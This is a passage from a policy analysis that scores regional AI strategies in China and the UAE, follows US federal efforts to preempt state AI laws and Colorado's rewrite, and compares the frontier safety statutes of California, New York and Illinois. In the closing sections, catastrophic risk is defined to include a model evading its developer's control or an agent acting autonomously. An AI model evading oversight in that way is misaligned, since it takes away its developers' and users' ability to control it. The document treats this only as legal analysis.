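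In the glossary, officials describe a "super economic individual" as someone who uses large models to do complex work that used to need a team. The usual abbreviation is OPC, for one-person company. Shenzhen has gone furthest with this idea. Its plan for 2026 and 2027 calls for more than ten OPC communities (Shenzhen Daily, *Shenzhen Action Plan for Building a Pioneer AI OPC Entrepreneurship Ecosystem (2026-2027)*, 2026), with over 100,000 square metres of planned floor space (Shenzhen Government Online). These communities make sense only if AI can do jobs for which a founder would otherwise hire people, which is level 2. If founders are supposed to leave their agents working overnight, the assumption is level 3.

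Shanghai's targets are also level 2. The city's industrial officials want 100,000 humanoid robots in factories by 2030 and AI agents in more than 80% of its larger industrial firms, according to Xinmin Evening News' *打好“主动仗”打造“强引擎”培育“好生态”* (2026).

Beijing's July 2026 measures on AI agents come closest to level 4. Beijing Fabu's *新政加持！北京智能体发展跑出“加速度”* (2026), the city's own account of the launch, reports that officials want to keep raising the upper limit of AI's intelligence through continual learning and "autonomous evolution" (自主进化). They will pay up to 100 million yuan (about $14 million) for a selected project.

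The context suggests that "autonomous evolution" means learning from experience, which is milder than the recursive self-improvement the English phrase brings to mind. Officials listed it next to online learning and continual learning. At the press conference, Lin Jianhua, a deputy director of the city's development and reform commission, talked about agents that collect data as they work and get smarter the more people use them. Such agents don't have to design a successor, but they would still be hard to test because their behaviour could change after the test. Another reader could reasonably give these measures a 4, but the evidence for 3 is stronger.

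Beijing's economic forecast is modest by comparison. The city's digital economy grew by 8.7% in 2025, and its target is around 8% a year to 2030. Officials who expected AI to transform the economy by 2030 would probably not plan for slower growth in the sector that includes it.

### Sichuan's target and what it was for

That 8%, like any other target in a Chinese local plan, is limited evidence of what officials assume. The Party leadership in Beijing decides which provincial leaders get promoted and judges them partly on how well they carry out national priorities, so a local plan has to show that officials have understood the latest priority. The plan also helps their province compete with others for companies and national money.

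According to an essay from the British innovation foundation Nesta, Sichuan, a large inland province, set a target for its core AI industry that was double Beijing's, although Beijing had more than 20 times as many AI firms. Sichuan is very unlikely to have based that target on a study of local companies.

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh's *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* reverses the order, giving Beijing 112 billion yuan for 2020 and Sichuan 50 billion. But Beijing had published no target for 2020, so the paper calculated one from a later year's figure and a growth rate. The order depends on which Beijing figure one uses.

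The pattern extends beyond Sichuan. Khanal and colleagues found that provincial targets for the core AI industry in 2020 added up to 432 billion yuan, almost three times the national target of 150 billion, even though only about half of the provinces had published a figure. They also found that the 2017 national plan emphasized security and international competition, while Anhui, another inland province, gave competition with other provinces as a main reason for its plan and noted that some of them had already published theirs.

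Announced funds can also be misleading. Tianjin's $15 billion AI fund drew comparisons that made US federal spending on AI research look small. But according to Nesta, the money didn't appear to be annual, mainly for research, or even actual spending.

Local governments also adopt targets set at higher levels. The State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), a national policy on spreading AI through the economy, called for AI agents and new smart devices to reach more than 90% adoption by 2030. Beijing's five-year plan repeats the 90% figure for the same products and year. Shijingshan, a Beijing district, then drafted an AI plan that promises to match both national and city arrangements (Shijingshan District Science and Technology Commission, *石景山区“十五五”时期人工智能产业发展规划*, 2026). Lu's *北京推动人工智能赋能工业互联网高质量发展* (2026) reported that Beijing's officials, in a 2026 plan for industrial AI, wrote that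 they would actively seek support from national ministries.

The copied 90% target is almost no evidence of what Beijing's officials believe, because they would have written it whether they expected 60% or 99%. Shanghai's 80% is slightly better evidence. It covers a group of firms that the national target doesn't single out, so somebody probably had to think about the number. But a factory with one agent in its purchasing office might still count as having adopted agents.

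Political targets can also be too low. The national target for the core AI industry in 2025 was 400 billion yuan, and the provinces' targets added up to 704 billion. Wang (2026) reported that Beijing alone expected to reach 450 billion that year, roughly half of the national total. That implies about 900 billion nationwide, so the provinces' supposedly inflated total was too low, unless officials had since widened their definition of the industry. The city now wants to reach more than 1 trillion yuan within about two years, which would require growth of nearly 50% a year.

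These industry-size targets are little evidence of how capable the governments expect AI to become, since a trillion-yuan industry could consist entirely of chatbots and cameras. For the same reason, the inland provinces' targets for 2025, 100 billion yuan in Sichuan and 50 billion in Anhui, can't support a capability score.

Beijing's digital economy plan marks each target as "anticipatory" or "binding". An anticipatory target describes what the government hopes the market will do, while officials have to answer for a binding one. Of the 12 main targets, 11 are anticipatory, including those for robots, AI in schools and the number of tokens (the small units of text that models process) per unit of electricity. The only binding target is for data centres to waste less power, by cutting the ratio of their total electricity use to the amount that reaches the computers from 1.40 to below 1.35.

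### Safety, security and control in Chinese plans

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", so an "AI safety" programme may be a cybersecurity programme. Beijing's digital economy plan uses cybersecurity terms for its AI 安全 facilities, which include a laboratory for "attack and defence" and a 靶场 (a shooting range, or test range) for models. These are the closest thing in the plan to a municipal testing centre, but the plan does not specify who would run them, when they would open, or whether developers would have to submit their models.

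In the same passage, officials name two risks of relying on AI, model failure and loss of computing power, and promise monitoring and emergency procedures for both. North Carolina has a similar plan for outages. Elsewhere in the plan, officials cover deepfakes, protection against AI-assisted attacks and the public's right to challenge a decision by an algorithm. They also promise, in half a sentence, to respond to AI's effect on jobs. The plan is at safety level 2 and does not address catastrophic harm or loss of control.

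In 2023, Beijing's officials showed some interest in the harder problem. Heide found that they wanted independent bodies to create tests for models, and more work on "intent alignment", which means getting AI to do what people want. The word for alignment (对齐) appears once in the 2026 plan, listed with understanding and generation for models that handle images and sound as well as text. There it probably means matching a picture to its caption.

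"Controllable" is also easy to misread. Beijing's July measures call for "independent and controllable" protocols for connecting agents, which in Chinese policy usually means that China doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. Scottish officials used "control" in much the same way. The safety measures in the July package cover malicious misuse, scanning agents for weaknesses, and using AI models to police other models, which is again level 2.

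Shanghai will pay up to 20 million yuan for a core technology project in industrial AI and up to 10 million for work on the 安全 (safety or security) of industrial models and agents, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市进一步推动“AI+制造”发展的若干措施* (2026). That is a fairly generous share for safety, if the money goes to safety rather than security. Shenzhen's 2025 plan calls for more trustworthy and reliable large models, which is level 1.

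These gaps are weak evidence about China as a whole, because national regulators run the security assessments and registration that chatbot developers must go through. A Chinese city has a better case for leaving frontier risks to national regulators than Scotland has for leaving them to the UK government.

### Abu Dhabi and Dubai

Abu Dhabi has promised to become the world's first "fully AI-native government" by 2027. It announced the strategy on 21 January 2025, with a budget of AED13 billion (about $3.5 billion) over three years, according to Akin's *Abu Dhabi Aims to be World’s First Fully AI-Native Government* (2025). The targets are to automate all government processes and introduce more than 200 AI systems, according to the UAE Government's federal portal. Microsoft and Core42, a local cloud company, are to provide a single cloud for the whole emirate that can handle over 11 million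 digital interactions a day.

The Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2025) wrote that staff were learning to use AI to "enhance, rather than replace" public service. That could be compatible with automating everything, since a resident might renew a permit without any official touching the application while the same officials spend more time on difficult cases. Ordinary software can already do a lot of that, so 100% automation is less dramatic than it sounds. It still means that machines take over a large part of clerical work, which is capability level 2, though someone who puts more weight on the promise about staff would rate it level 1.

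The deadline is better evidence of what the emirate expects. A government that sets a budget in January 2025 and wants to finish by 2027 must be relying mostly on AI that already exists or is nearly ready. In January 2026 the department reported on its progress and kept the 2027 goal. That is encouraging, but "AI-native" has no agreed meaning, so the emirate can largely decide for itself whether it has succeeded.

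On risk, the strategy includes guidelines to ensure high cybersecurity standards, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *Abu Dhabi to Become World’s First Fully AI-Powered Government by 2027*. Every government body also has a chief data and AI officer, whose job includes governance. This is safety level 2. An emirate that runs all of its services on one cloud has an unusually strong reason to plan for cloud failures.

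Dubai's main plan is its Universal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence, launched in April 2024. Its first steps were to appoint a chief AI officer in every government body, hold an AI week in schools, create a business licence for AI companies and provide land for data centres. All of these would be worthwhile even if AI could only draft text and search for information, so the blueprint is at capability level 1, despite its economic target of AED100 billion a year from digital projects.

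| Government | Plans | Capability level | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 2023 | Measures on "general artificial intelligence" | 1, with a note on AGI research | 2, with a note on intent alignment |
| Beijing, 2026 | Digital economy plan to 2030, measures on agents | 3 | 2 |
| Shanghai, 2026 | Industrial targets to 2030, support for AI in manufacturing | 2 | 1 or 2, depending on what 安全 covers |
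| Shenzhen, 2025–2026 | AI action plan, plan for one-person companies | 2 | 1 |
| Sichuan and Anhui | Industry targets for 2025 | Not scored | Not scored |
| Abu Dhabi, 2025 | Digital strategy to 2027 | 2 | 2 |
| Dubai, 2024 | Universal Blueprint | 1 | Not scored |

### What an emirate and a Chinese city can promise alone

Abu Dhabi controls far more of what its plan needs. Under the UAE's constitution each emirate owns its natural resources, and Abu Dhabi has most of the country's oil. The emirate's government can set a three-year budget, choose a cloud provider and set aside land and power, including for a very large data-centre campus, without asking a higher authority for money.

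Beijing can subsidise projects, buy AI for its own offices and open its hospitals and schools to trials. It also plans to write local AI legislation. But its computing plan depends on clusters in Tianjin, Hebei, Inner Mongolia and Shanxi, because the city wants to use green electricity from nearby areas and further west. Beijing's mayor can't order those governments to build anything, which gives the city another reason to write plans that the national government will like.

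Abu Dhabi's budget is better evidence of its leaders' beliefs than Beijing's targets are of theirs, because Abu Dhabi's leaders had no superiors to impress. But they did want to impress investors, and being "the world's first" helps with that.

Neither Beijing nor Abu Dhabi can guarantee a supply of advanced chips. Beijing's officials admitted in July that they were still short of high-performance computing, and Abu Dhabi needs American export licences for the best processors. Abu Dhabi also has fewer AI companies to work with. Inc. Arabia reports that the emirate is relying on G42 for infrastructure, a state research council for language models and a local university for training. Beijing has more than 2,500 AI companies, about half of China's total by Wang's account, including several that build leading models. A city law in Beijing could affect how companies develop frontier AI, whereas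 Abu Dhabi's influence comes mainly from what it buys, funds and hosts.

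## Checking whether a regional government has the legal power and the staff to act

Abu Dhabi's leaders can carry out most of what they announce without asking anyone. Few other regional governments can, because a court or a national parliament may overrule them, or because nobody has the job of doing what the plan describes. An official can find out most of this before the press conference by asking four questions:

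1. Does the constitution, or the law that set up this government, grant the power?
2. Does national law displace the measure, or might it soon?
3. Can anyone enforce it against a company outside the territory?
4. Who will run it, and do they have the money and authority?

Strategies are often weakest on who will carry out a proposed measure, which readers can check without a lawyer. North Carolina's council published no funding sources, and the members of Illinois's AI Cabinet are unpaid.

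### Which powers regional governments hold

Four powers matter most for advanced AI. Control over permits and energy determines where data centres are built, and control over purchasing determines which AI a government uses. Product safety law is the closest existing equivalent to safety rules for AI models, and civil liability law determines who pays when something goes wrong. The table simplifies all four, and courts in all of these countries still disagree about their exact limits.

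| Country | Permits and energy | Purchasing | Product safety | Civil liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | States and cities control land use, and states regulate retail electricity; Washington regulates wholesale power between states | Each state for itself | Shared, and federal rules win where they conflict | States, unless Congress steps in |
| Canada | Provinces; Ottawa controls power lines that cross borders | Each province, within trade agreements | Mostly Ottawa | Provinces |
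| Germany | *Länder* and municipalities grant building permits; energy law is mostly federal and EU | Each *Land*, within EU and federal rules | EU and federal law, which *Land* inspectors largely enforce | Federal and EU law |
| Spain | Regions plan land use and municipalities license buildings; Madrid authorises the largest power plants | Each region, within EU and national rules | EU and national law, with regional inspectors | Mostly national and EU law |
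| United Kingdom | Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland control planning; Westminster controls most electricity policy outside Northern Ireland | Devolved governments set many of their own rules | Westminster, with EU rules for goods in Northern Ireland | Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own civil law, but Westminster controls product liability in Scotland |
| Australia | States, most of which share one electricity law | Each state for itself | Shared, under a single consumer law | Mostly states; the shared consumer law covers defective products |
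| India | States control land and share power over electricity with Delhi | Each state for itself | Mostly national | Shared, and national law normally wins |
| China | Provinces and cities grant approvals that Beijing has delegated to them | Local governments, under national procurement law | National law, with local enforcement | National law |

Purchasing is the one power that every government in the table can use, usually within rules set by others. Power over liability varies most. A Bavarian minister who promised to make AI developers pay for the harm they cause would need a federal or EU law, while an Ontario minister would need only a provincial statute. Power over product safety is mostly national, and even in the United States, Congress could take it over. US states have been able to write laws on frontier models largely because Congress hasn't written one.

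American states also have a lot of influence over AI through the industries they already regulate. Sanders (2026), in *States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI*, notes that they are the main regulators of health care, education, insurance, professional licences and land use. A state insurance commissioner can therefore restrict how insurers use AI agents without waiting for an AI law. In 22 states, the state is also the main regulator of workplace safety. States administer Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, which pays for about a fifth of US health spending. Cities have much less room to act because they hold only the powers that a higher government gives them.

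### What the EU AI Act leaves to regions

The EU AI Act binds every region directly. Member states can't add their own restrictions on developing, selling or using AI unless the Act expressly allows it, and the same limit applies to their regions. So Catalonia could not pass its own version of California's Senate Bill 53. The gravest risks fall under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which only the European Commission enforces.

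The Act allows stricter national law in a few areas, and the country's constitution determines whether a region can use these exceptions. One exception lets countries give workers more protection when employers use AI. It doesn't help Catalonia, because only Spain's national parliament can pass labour legislation. Another lets countries set tighter limits on remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition by the police. The German *Länder* make most of their own police law, so Hesse's parliament can decide whether Hesse's police may use this technology at all.

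Regions and cities may also set up their own "regulatory sandboxes", which are supervised programmes where companies test AI systems before selling them. They still control land, and they can refuse to buy a system, as Barcelona does for certain high-risk uses. Once the rules on high-risk AI apply, regional governments will also have to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it, and register it. A region's power to act on advanced AI is therefore mostly limited to its own offices, building sites and police.

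### Executive Order 14365, step by step

Pre-emption means that national law displaces a state's law. In the United States, only a federal law or an agency rule made under powers from Congress can do that. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 didn't displace any state law because it is an instruction to his own officials, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs several agencies to try to weaken state laws by other means.

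| Who | Task | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Done on 9 January |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Still unpublished on 29 April |
| Commerce Department | Set conditions on leftover broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Guidance still incomplete in September |
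| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when consumer law overrides state rules that change AI's "truthful outputs" | 11 March 2026 | Proposal in July |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce's list | Waiting on the list |
| White House advisers | Recommend a federal law that pre-empts conflicting state laws | None | Several bills in Congress |

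The Justice Department created the task force through an internal memo, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026). The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws. It can argue that they interfere with interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations override them, or that they are otherwise unlawful.

The broadband penalty and the reporting standard both depend on the Commerce Department's list. The list would also guide the lawsuits brought by the Justice Department's task force, according to S&P Global (2026). *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) noted that the list was still missing seven weeks after the deadline. Without it, state legislators could not find out whether a bill would cost their state money.

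*More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) put the money left in the federal broadband programme at $21 billion. The order would make states on the list ineligible for "non-deployment" funds (money that isn't for building networks). Senators from both parties have pressed the Commerce Department for its plans after it repeatedly missed its own deadlines (*Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds*, Roll Call, 2026). Trump also told every agency to consider attaching conditions to its other discretionary grants. A state that already has a conflicting AI law could get such a grant by signing a binding promise not to enforce the law while the grant runs.

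These conditions are open to legal challenge. The Supreme Court has held since the 1980s that conditions on federal grants to states must be unambiguous and related to the purpose of the money, and regulating hiring algorithms has no obvious connection to rural broadband. To try to show one, the order directs the Commerce Department to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects.

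In November, California tried a different approach. It accepted $1.4 billion in broadband money but sent the Commerce Department a letter arguing that the terms were vague and didn't override state law. Advocacy groups had wanted the state to refuse the money because they feared for its regulations. The Trump administration gave the letter little weight, according to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). If a court agrees with California, the state will keep both the money and its regulations, but a state with a smaller legal department might not want to take that risk.

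The FTC's proposal is the weakest of these efforts, partly because it is a policy statement, which doesn't bind courts. The FTC (2026) argued that Colorado's AI Act seems to push companies into altering what their models say, and that the federal ban on deceptive business practices therefore overrides it by implication. Colorado had repealed the act about seven weeks before the announcement. The digital rights group EFF (2026) replied that the agency can't pre-empt state laws that Congress hasn't displaced. Miller and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that even some supporters of pre-emption doubted the proposal would work.

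In the order, Trump told his advisers to draft a federal law that leaves alone state rules on child safety, data centres and computing infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. This limit applies only to the draft law, so it does not bind the Justice Department's task force. In August the department backed a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

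### How far a state's law can reach

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts read this as a limit on the states as well. A state may not discriminate against businesses from elsewhere or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify.

The limit is looser than the executive order implies. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs. Nearly all the farms were in other states, but the justices refused to strike the law down merely because it changed how farmers there did business. A law covering AI models that companies offer to a state's residents looks a lot like the pork law. A law dictating how a Texas company trains a model it never offers in the state would be much riskier legally.

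Interstate commerce is the first of the task force's suggested arguments, but Cooper and colleagues observed that the Justice Department left it out of its complaint against Colorado. Perhaps the department's lawyers thought the pork ruling had made the argument too weak, or perhaps they preferred to complain about "woke ideology". The First Amendment is probably a bigger threat to state laws that make developers publish information, because companies can argue that the state is forcing them to speak. xAI made that argument against Colorado. It has also sued over a California law on disclosing training data, but a judge refused to block that law while the case continues, and xAI has appealed.

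A state may have the legal power to regulate a distant company but be unable to make it comply. California has an unusual advantage because, as *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* from Governor Gavin Newsom's office reports, 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state. No frontier developer has its headquarters in Oregon. If Oregon required a "kill switch", it could fine a company that sells there or refuse to buy from it, but it would have nobody to fine over a model that residents had downloaded from an anonymous website. Officials in such states can achieve more by regulating local businesses that use AI, because those businesses have an address in the state.

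### Where the bills in Congress stand

Congress could settle most questions about states' legal power to regulate AI, but it hasn't. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Three newer proposals are more serious.

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After seven weeks of comments, they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department, according to a press release on Capitol Releases.

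In exchange, states could not create new duties for AI developers in those same areas of transparency, auditing and incident reporting where the risks are catastrophic. These three areas make up most of what state frontier laws cover. States could still enforce general laws that aren't aimed at AI, according to a summary by the bill tracker PRIA. The word "new" leaves some doubt about what would happen to existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

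The bill went to House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending there. In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and unpassed bills lapse then. Their sponsors will probably reintroduce them, with the governors' request to spare state laws under consideration. A state official writing a bill for the 2027 session should assume that federal law may override it, and that the parts on developer transparency and audits are the most likely to be overridden.

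### One national rule or many state ones

Trump argues in the order that fifty sets of rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, and that some states end up regulating people outside their borders. Some Democrats who support regulation, including Colorado's governor and attorney general, also find the point about fifty sets of rules persuasive. A stronger argument, which Trump doesn't make, is that a model that could help somebody build a weapon is equally dangerous in every state, so it makes little sense for its safety testing to depend on which legislatures have acted. A national agency can also see classified intelligence and hire specialists whom Montana couldn't afford.

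One argument for state action is that states already have relevant expertise, since they license nurses and inspect workplaces. Sanders, who runs a nonprofit that promotes AI safety at state level, adds that people won't trust AI until someone can hold its makers accountable. He admits that AI changes faster than laws do and that proof of harm may come too late, but he thinks governors and agencies can act faster through guidance, purchasing and agreements between states. Newsom's office argued more bluntly that leaving AI to the federal government would mean having no safeguards at all.

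There is no national rule yet, so nobody has to choose between one and the state rules. The order challenges state laws immediately but leaves Congress to replace them, so it is a poor approach even for people who want a single standard. Something like the FRONTIER Act is much better, at least for duties on developers, provided the federal rules are as strict as the state rules they displace. For nurses, schools and hiring, it is tolerable for rules to differ between states. The "patchwork" of state rules is also less extensive than the word suggests, because the largest group of state AI bills in 2025 was about agencies' own use of AI.

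### Colorado's law, the lawsuit and the rewrite

Colorado's 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans or education. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the law defined to include unequal results as well as unequal treatment. Developers also had to disclose how they trained a system, and businesses using it had to assess its impact and tell people when it was involved in a decision about them.

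On 9 April 2026 xAI sued, claiming that Colorado's law compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied people equal protection. On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case, making only the equal protection argument. It objected that companies would have to discriminate by race or sex to avoid unequal results, and that the law let them discriminate on purpose if the aim was diversity. The parties then agreed that xAI wouldn't ask for an injunction until Colorado's attorney general had finished writing his rules, and that he wouldn't enforce the law against xAI in the meantime.

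On 14 May, three weeks after the Justice Department stepped in, Colorado repealed its AI Act and replaced it with the narrower Senate Bill 26-189, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new act as focusing more on the outcomes of AI systems than on the technology itself. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

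Local opposition explains why Colorado wanted a narrower AI law, and most of it came before pressure from Washington. Business groups and technology companies had lobbied for changes since 2024, Governor Jared Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser had both expressed reservations, and lawmakers had postponed the law in 2025. By early 2026, a task force had proposed amendments. All of this happened before xAI went to court, and the lobbying and postponement also came before Trump's order.

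The lawsuit clearly caused the promise not to enforce, and it may also have affected the timing of the new law. Cooper and colleagues wrote on 29 April that lawmakers had agreed only on delay, and two weeks later they had a new law. But Colorado's legislative session ends in the first half of May and the old law was due to start on 30 June, so lawmakers had to act before the session ended or postpone the old law again. They had faced a similar deadline in 2025 and chosen delay. The lawsuit or the task force's draft could explain why they passed a new law in 2026 instead, but the dates alone don't show which.

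Colorado changed the law before any court had ruled on the Justice Department's arguments, so other states can't treat them as a precedent. The episode still caused a long delay. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the attorney general had scheduled a 26 October hearing on rules for the new act and that enforcement was suspended. The suspension seems broader than the original promise, which covered only xAI. If the new act starts on time, it will take effect about 31 months after the first one passed.

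### Who will run it

At least 46 US states have put someone in charge of AI, but most of those people can't do very much, according to a survey of state AI officers by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), whose members run the states' IT. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reported the results on 17 November. In 25 states, an official has AI in their title. In 2023, fewer than a fifth of states had a chief AI officer or similar.

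| NASCIO's 2026 survey of state AI officers | Share |
|---|---|
| State has AI policies or guidance | 97% |
| State has a process for reviewing agencies' proposed uses | 83% |
| Officer's remit covers all executive agencies | 72% |
| Officer can enforce AI policies | Just over half |
| Officer can set policies alone | 44% |
| Officer shares that power with another body | 16% |
| State has no dedicated AI budget | 56% |
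| Officer names too few staff as one of the biggest challenges | 75% |

The survey covered 33 states and territories, so one response changes a result by about three percentage points, and small differences are not meaningful. States that have done little about AI may also have been less likely to respond, in which case the actual situation is worse than the survey suggests. NASCIO recommends giving chief AI officers full authority over standards. An association of IT chiefs could be expected to recommend this, but the figures support it.

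Almost half of these officers would have no power to make a state agency, such as a benefits office, switch off an AI agent that started doing something dangerous. Most of the posts were created by a directive from the state's chief information officer, not by statute or governor's order, so the next chief information officer could abolish them. 76% of the officers are the first to hold their job in its current form, so they have no predecessor to learn from.

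Other new state posts have gained staff slowly. NASCIO has promoted the role of state chief privacy officer for more than ten years, yet only 43% of these officers have privacy staff reporting to them, up from 35% in 2024, according to NASCIO's *The 2026 State Chief Privacy Officer Survey* (2026). The median team is three people. AI officers may gain staff faster because AI gets more attention, but a strategy that needs a team of twenty by 2027 is probably unrealistic in most states.

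These officials also mostly supervise the government's own AI. About three-quarters of respondents use the risk framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, which StateScoop describes as covering accuracy, privacy, security and bias. A state that did all of that well would still be at safety level 1 or 2. Judging the quality of a frontier developer's safety tests requires different staff, and nothing in the reported results suggests that states have them.

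A study from the UC Berkeley School of Information by Eric Hysen, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Homeland Security, found some form of AI governance in 43 states. StateScoop's *States move to formalize AI governance as adoption expands, report finds* reports that its scope and openness varied widely. Hysen's playbook recommends governance councils, clear rules on human oversight, and monitoring of systems after agencies start using them. He also wants agencies to assess the risk of AI-powered cyberattacks and of attacks on their AI.

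His most practical advice is to build AI checks into purchasing, cybersecurity and daily operations, which already have staff, instead of running them as a separate compliance process. A purchasing office already has lawyers, a budget and the power to refuse a contract, which is more than most state AI officers have.

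## Writing safety rules for frontier AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for frontier AI developers, and the laws are so similar that a fourth state could easily copy one. Its lawmakers would still have to decide which developers to cover, what those companies must publish, which incidents they must report and how quickly, who checks their claims, and how to penalize violations.

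The comparison below is based on the text of three state statutes. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is a copy of Senate Bill 53 in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the final text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is usually called SB 315.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
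|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later |
| Frontier developer | Trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| "Large" frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Large developers publish | A safety framework, and risk summaries with each new model | Same | Same, with summaries that machines can read |
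| Reports on risks from internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Same as New York |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
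| Outside check | None required | None required, but the office can write more rules | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
| First public report on incidents | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

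None of these laws stops a company from releasing a dangerous model, though New York's nearly did. The law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a 2025 bill that barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained that its duties were too vague, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the text with one modelled on California's law and removed the ban.

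### Whom the laws cover and what companies publish

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred million billion billion calculations, includes any later fine-tuning. A company knows roughly how much computing it's buying before it starts training, so it can tell in advance whether the law applies. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and need another law.

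The revenue test has a gap too. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars to build the world's most capable model, but has sold nothing yet, isn't a "large" developer. It must still publish basic facts about each new model and report incidents, but the main penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers. A start-up that hid an incident would therefore pay nothing unless prosecutors found another law to use.

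A large developer's main duty is to publish a "frontier AI framework", its written plan for catastrophic risks. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and what it does if a model gets around oversight inside the company. The company must also follow the plan, which gives it a reason to write a vague one, because vague promises are hard to break. New York's lawmakers seem to have noticed this, since they require developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California's ask only how they approach it.

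With each new model, large developers must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. They can publish this on the day of release, so outsiders may have no time to read it beforehand. Models used only inside a company need no public report, although AI that helps build its successor would probably appear there first. For those models the state gets a confidential summary, normally every three months. At METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks AI can finish would nearly double between summaries.

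### When the Illinois law takes effect

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The Daily Herald reported that lawmakers had moved the law's effective date from 2027 to 2028, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gave it as 1 January 2027, with the main duties starting a year later.

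The law firm is right. Section 99 sets the act's start date at 1 January 2027. Section 10 delays the safety frameworks and audits until 1 January 2028, which is probably what the newspaper meant. Registration, whistleblower protection and incident reporting all start in 2027.

Because of the split, a large developer that releases a model during 2027 must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, even though Illinois won't yet require it to have one. This hardly matters in practice, because California already requires a framework.

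### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 is mostly about "catastrophic risk", and the other two states copied its definition. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

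Some examples show where the limits are:

- A model helps somebody make a pathogen that kills 60 people. This counts, unless the same information was easy to find elsewhere.
- An agent left to itself shuts down a power grid and does $2 billion in damage. This counts.
- A criminal directs a model step by step through the same attack. This probably doesn't count, because a person was supervising.
- A thousand separate frauds cost victims $5 million each. This doesn't count, because no single incident reaches $1 billion.
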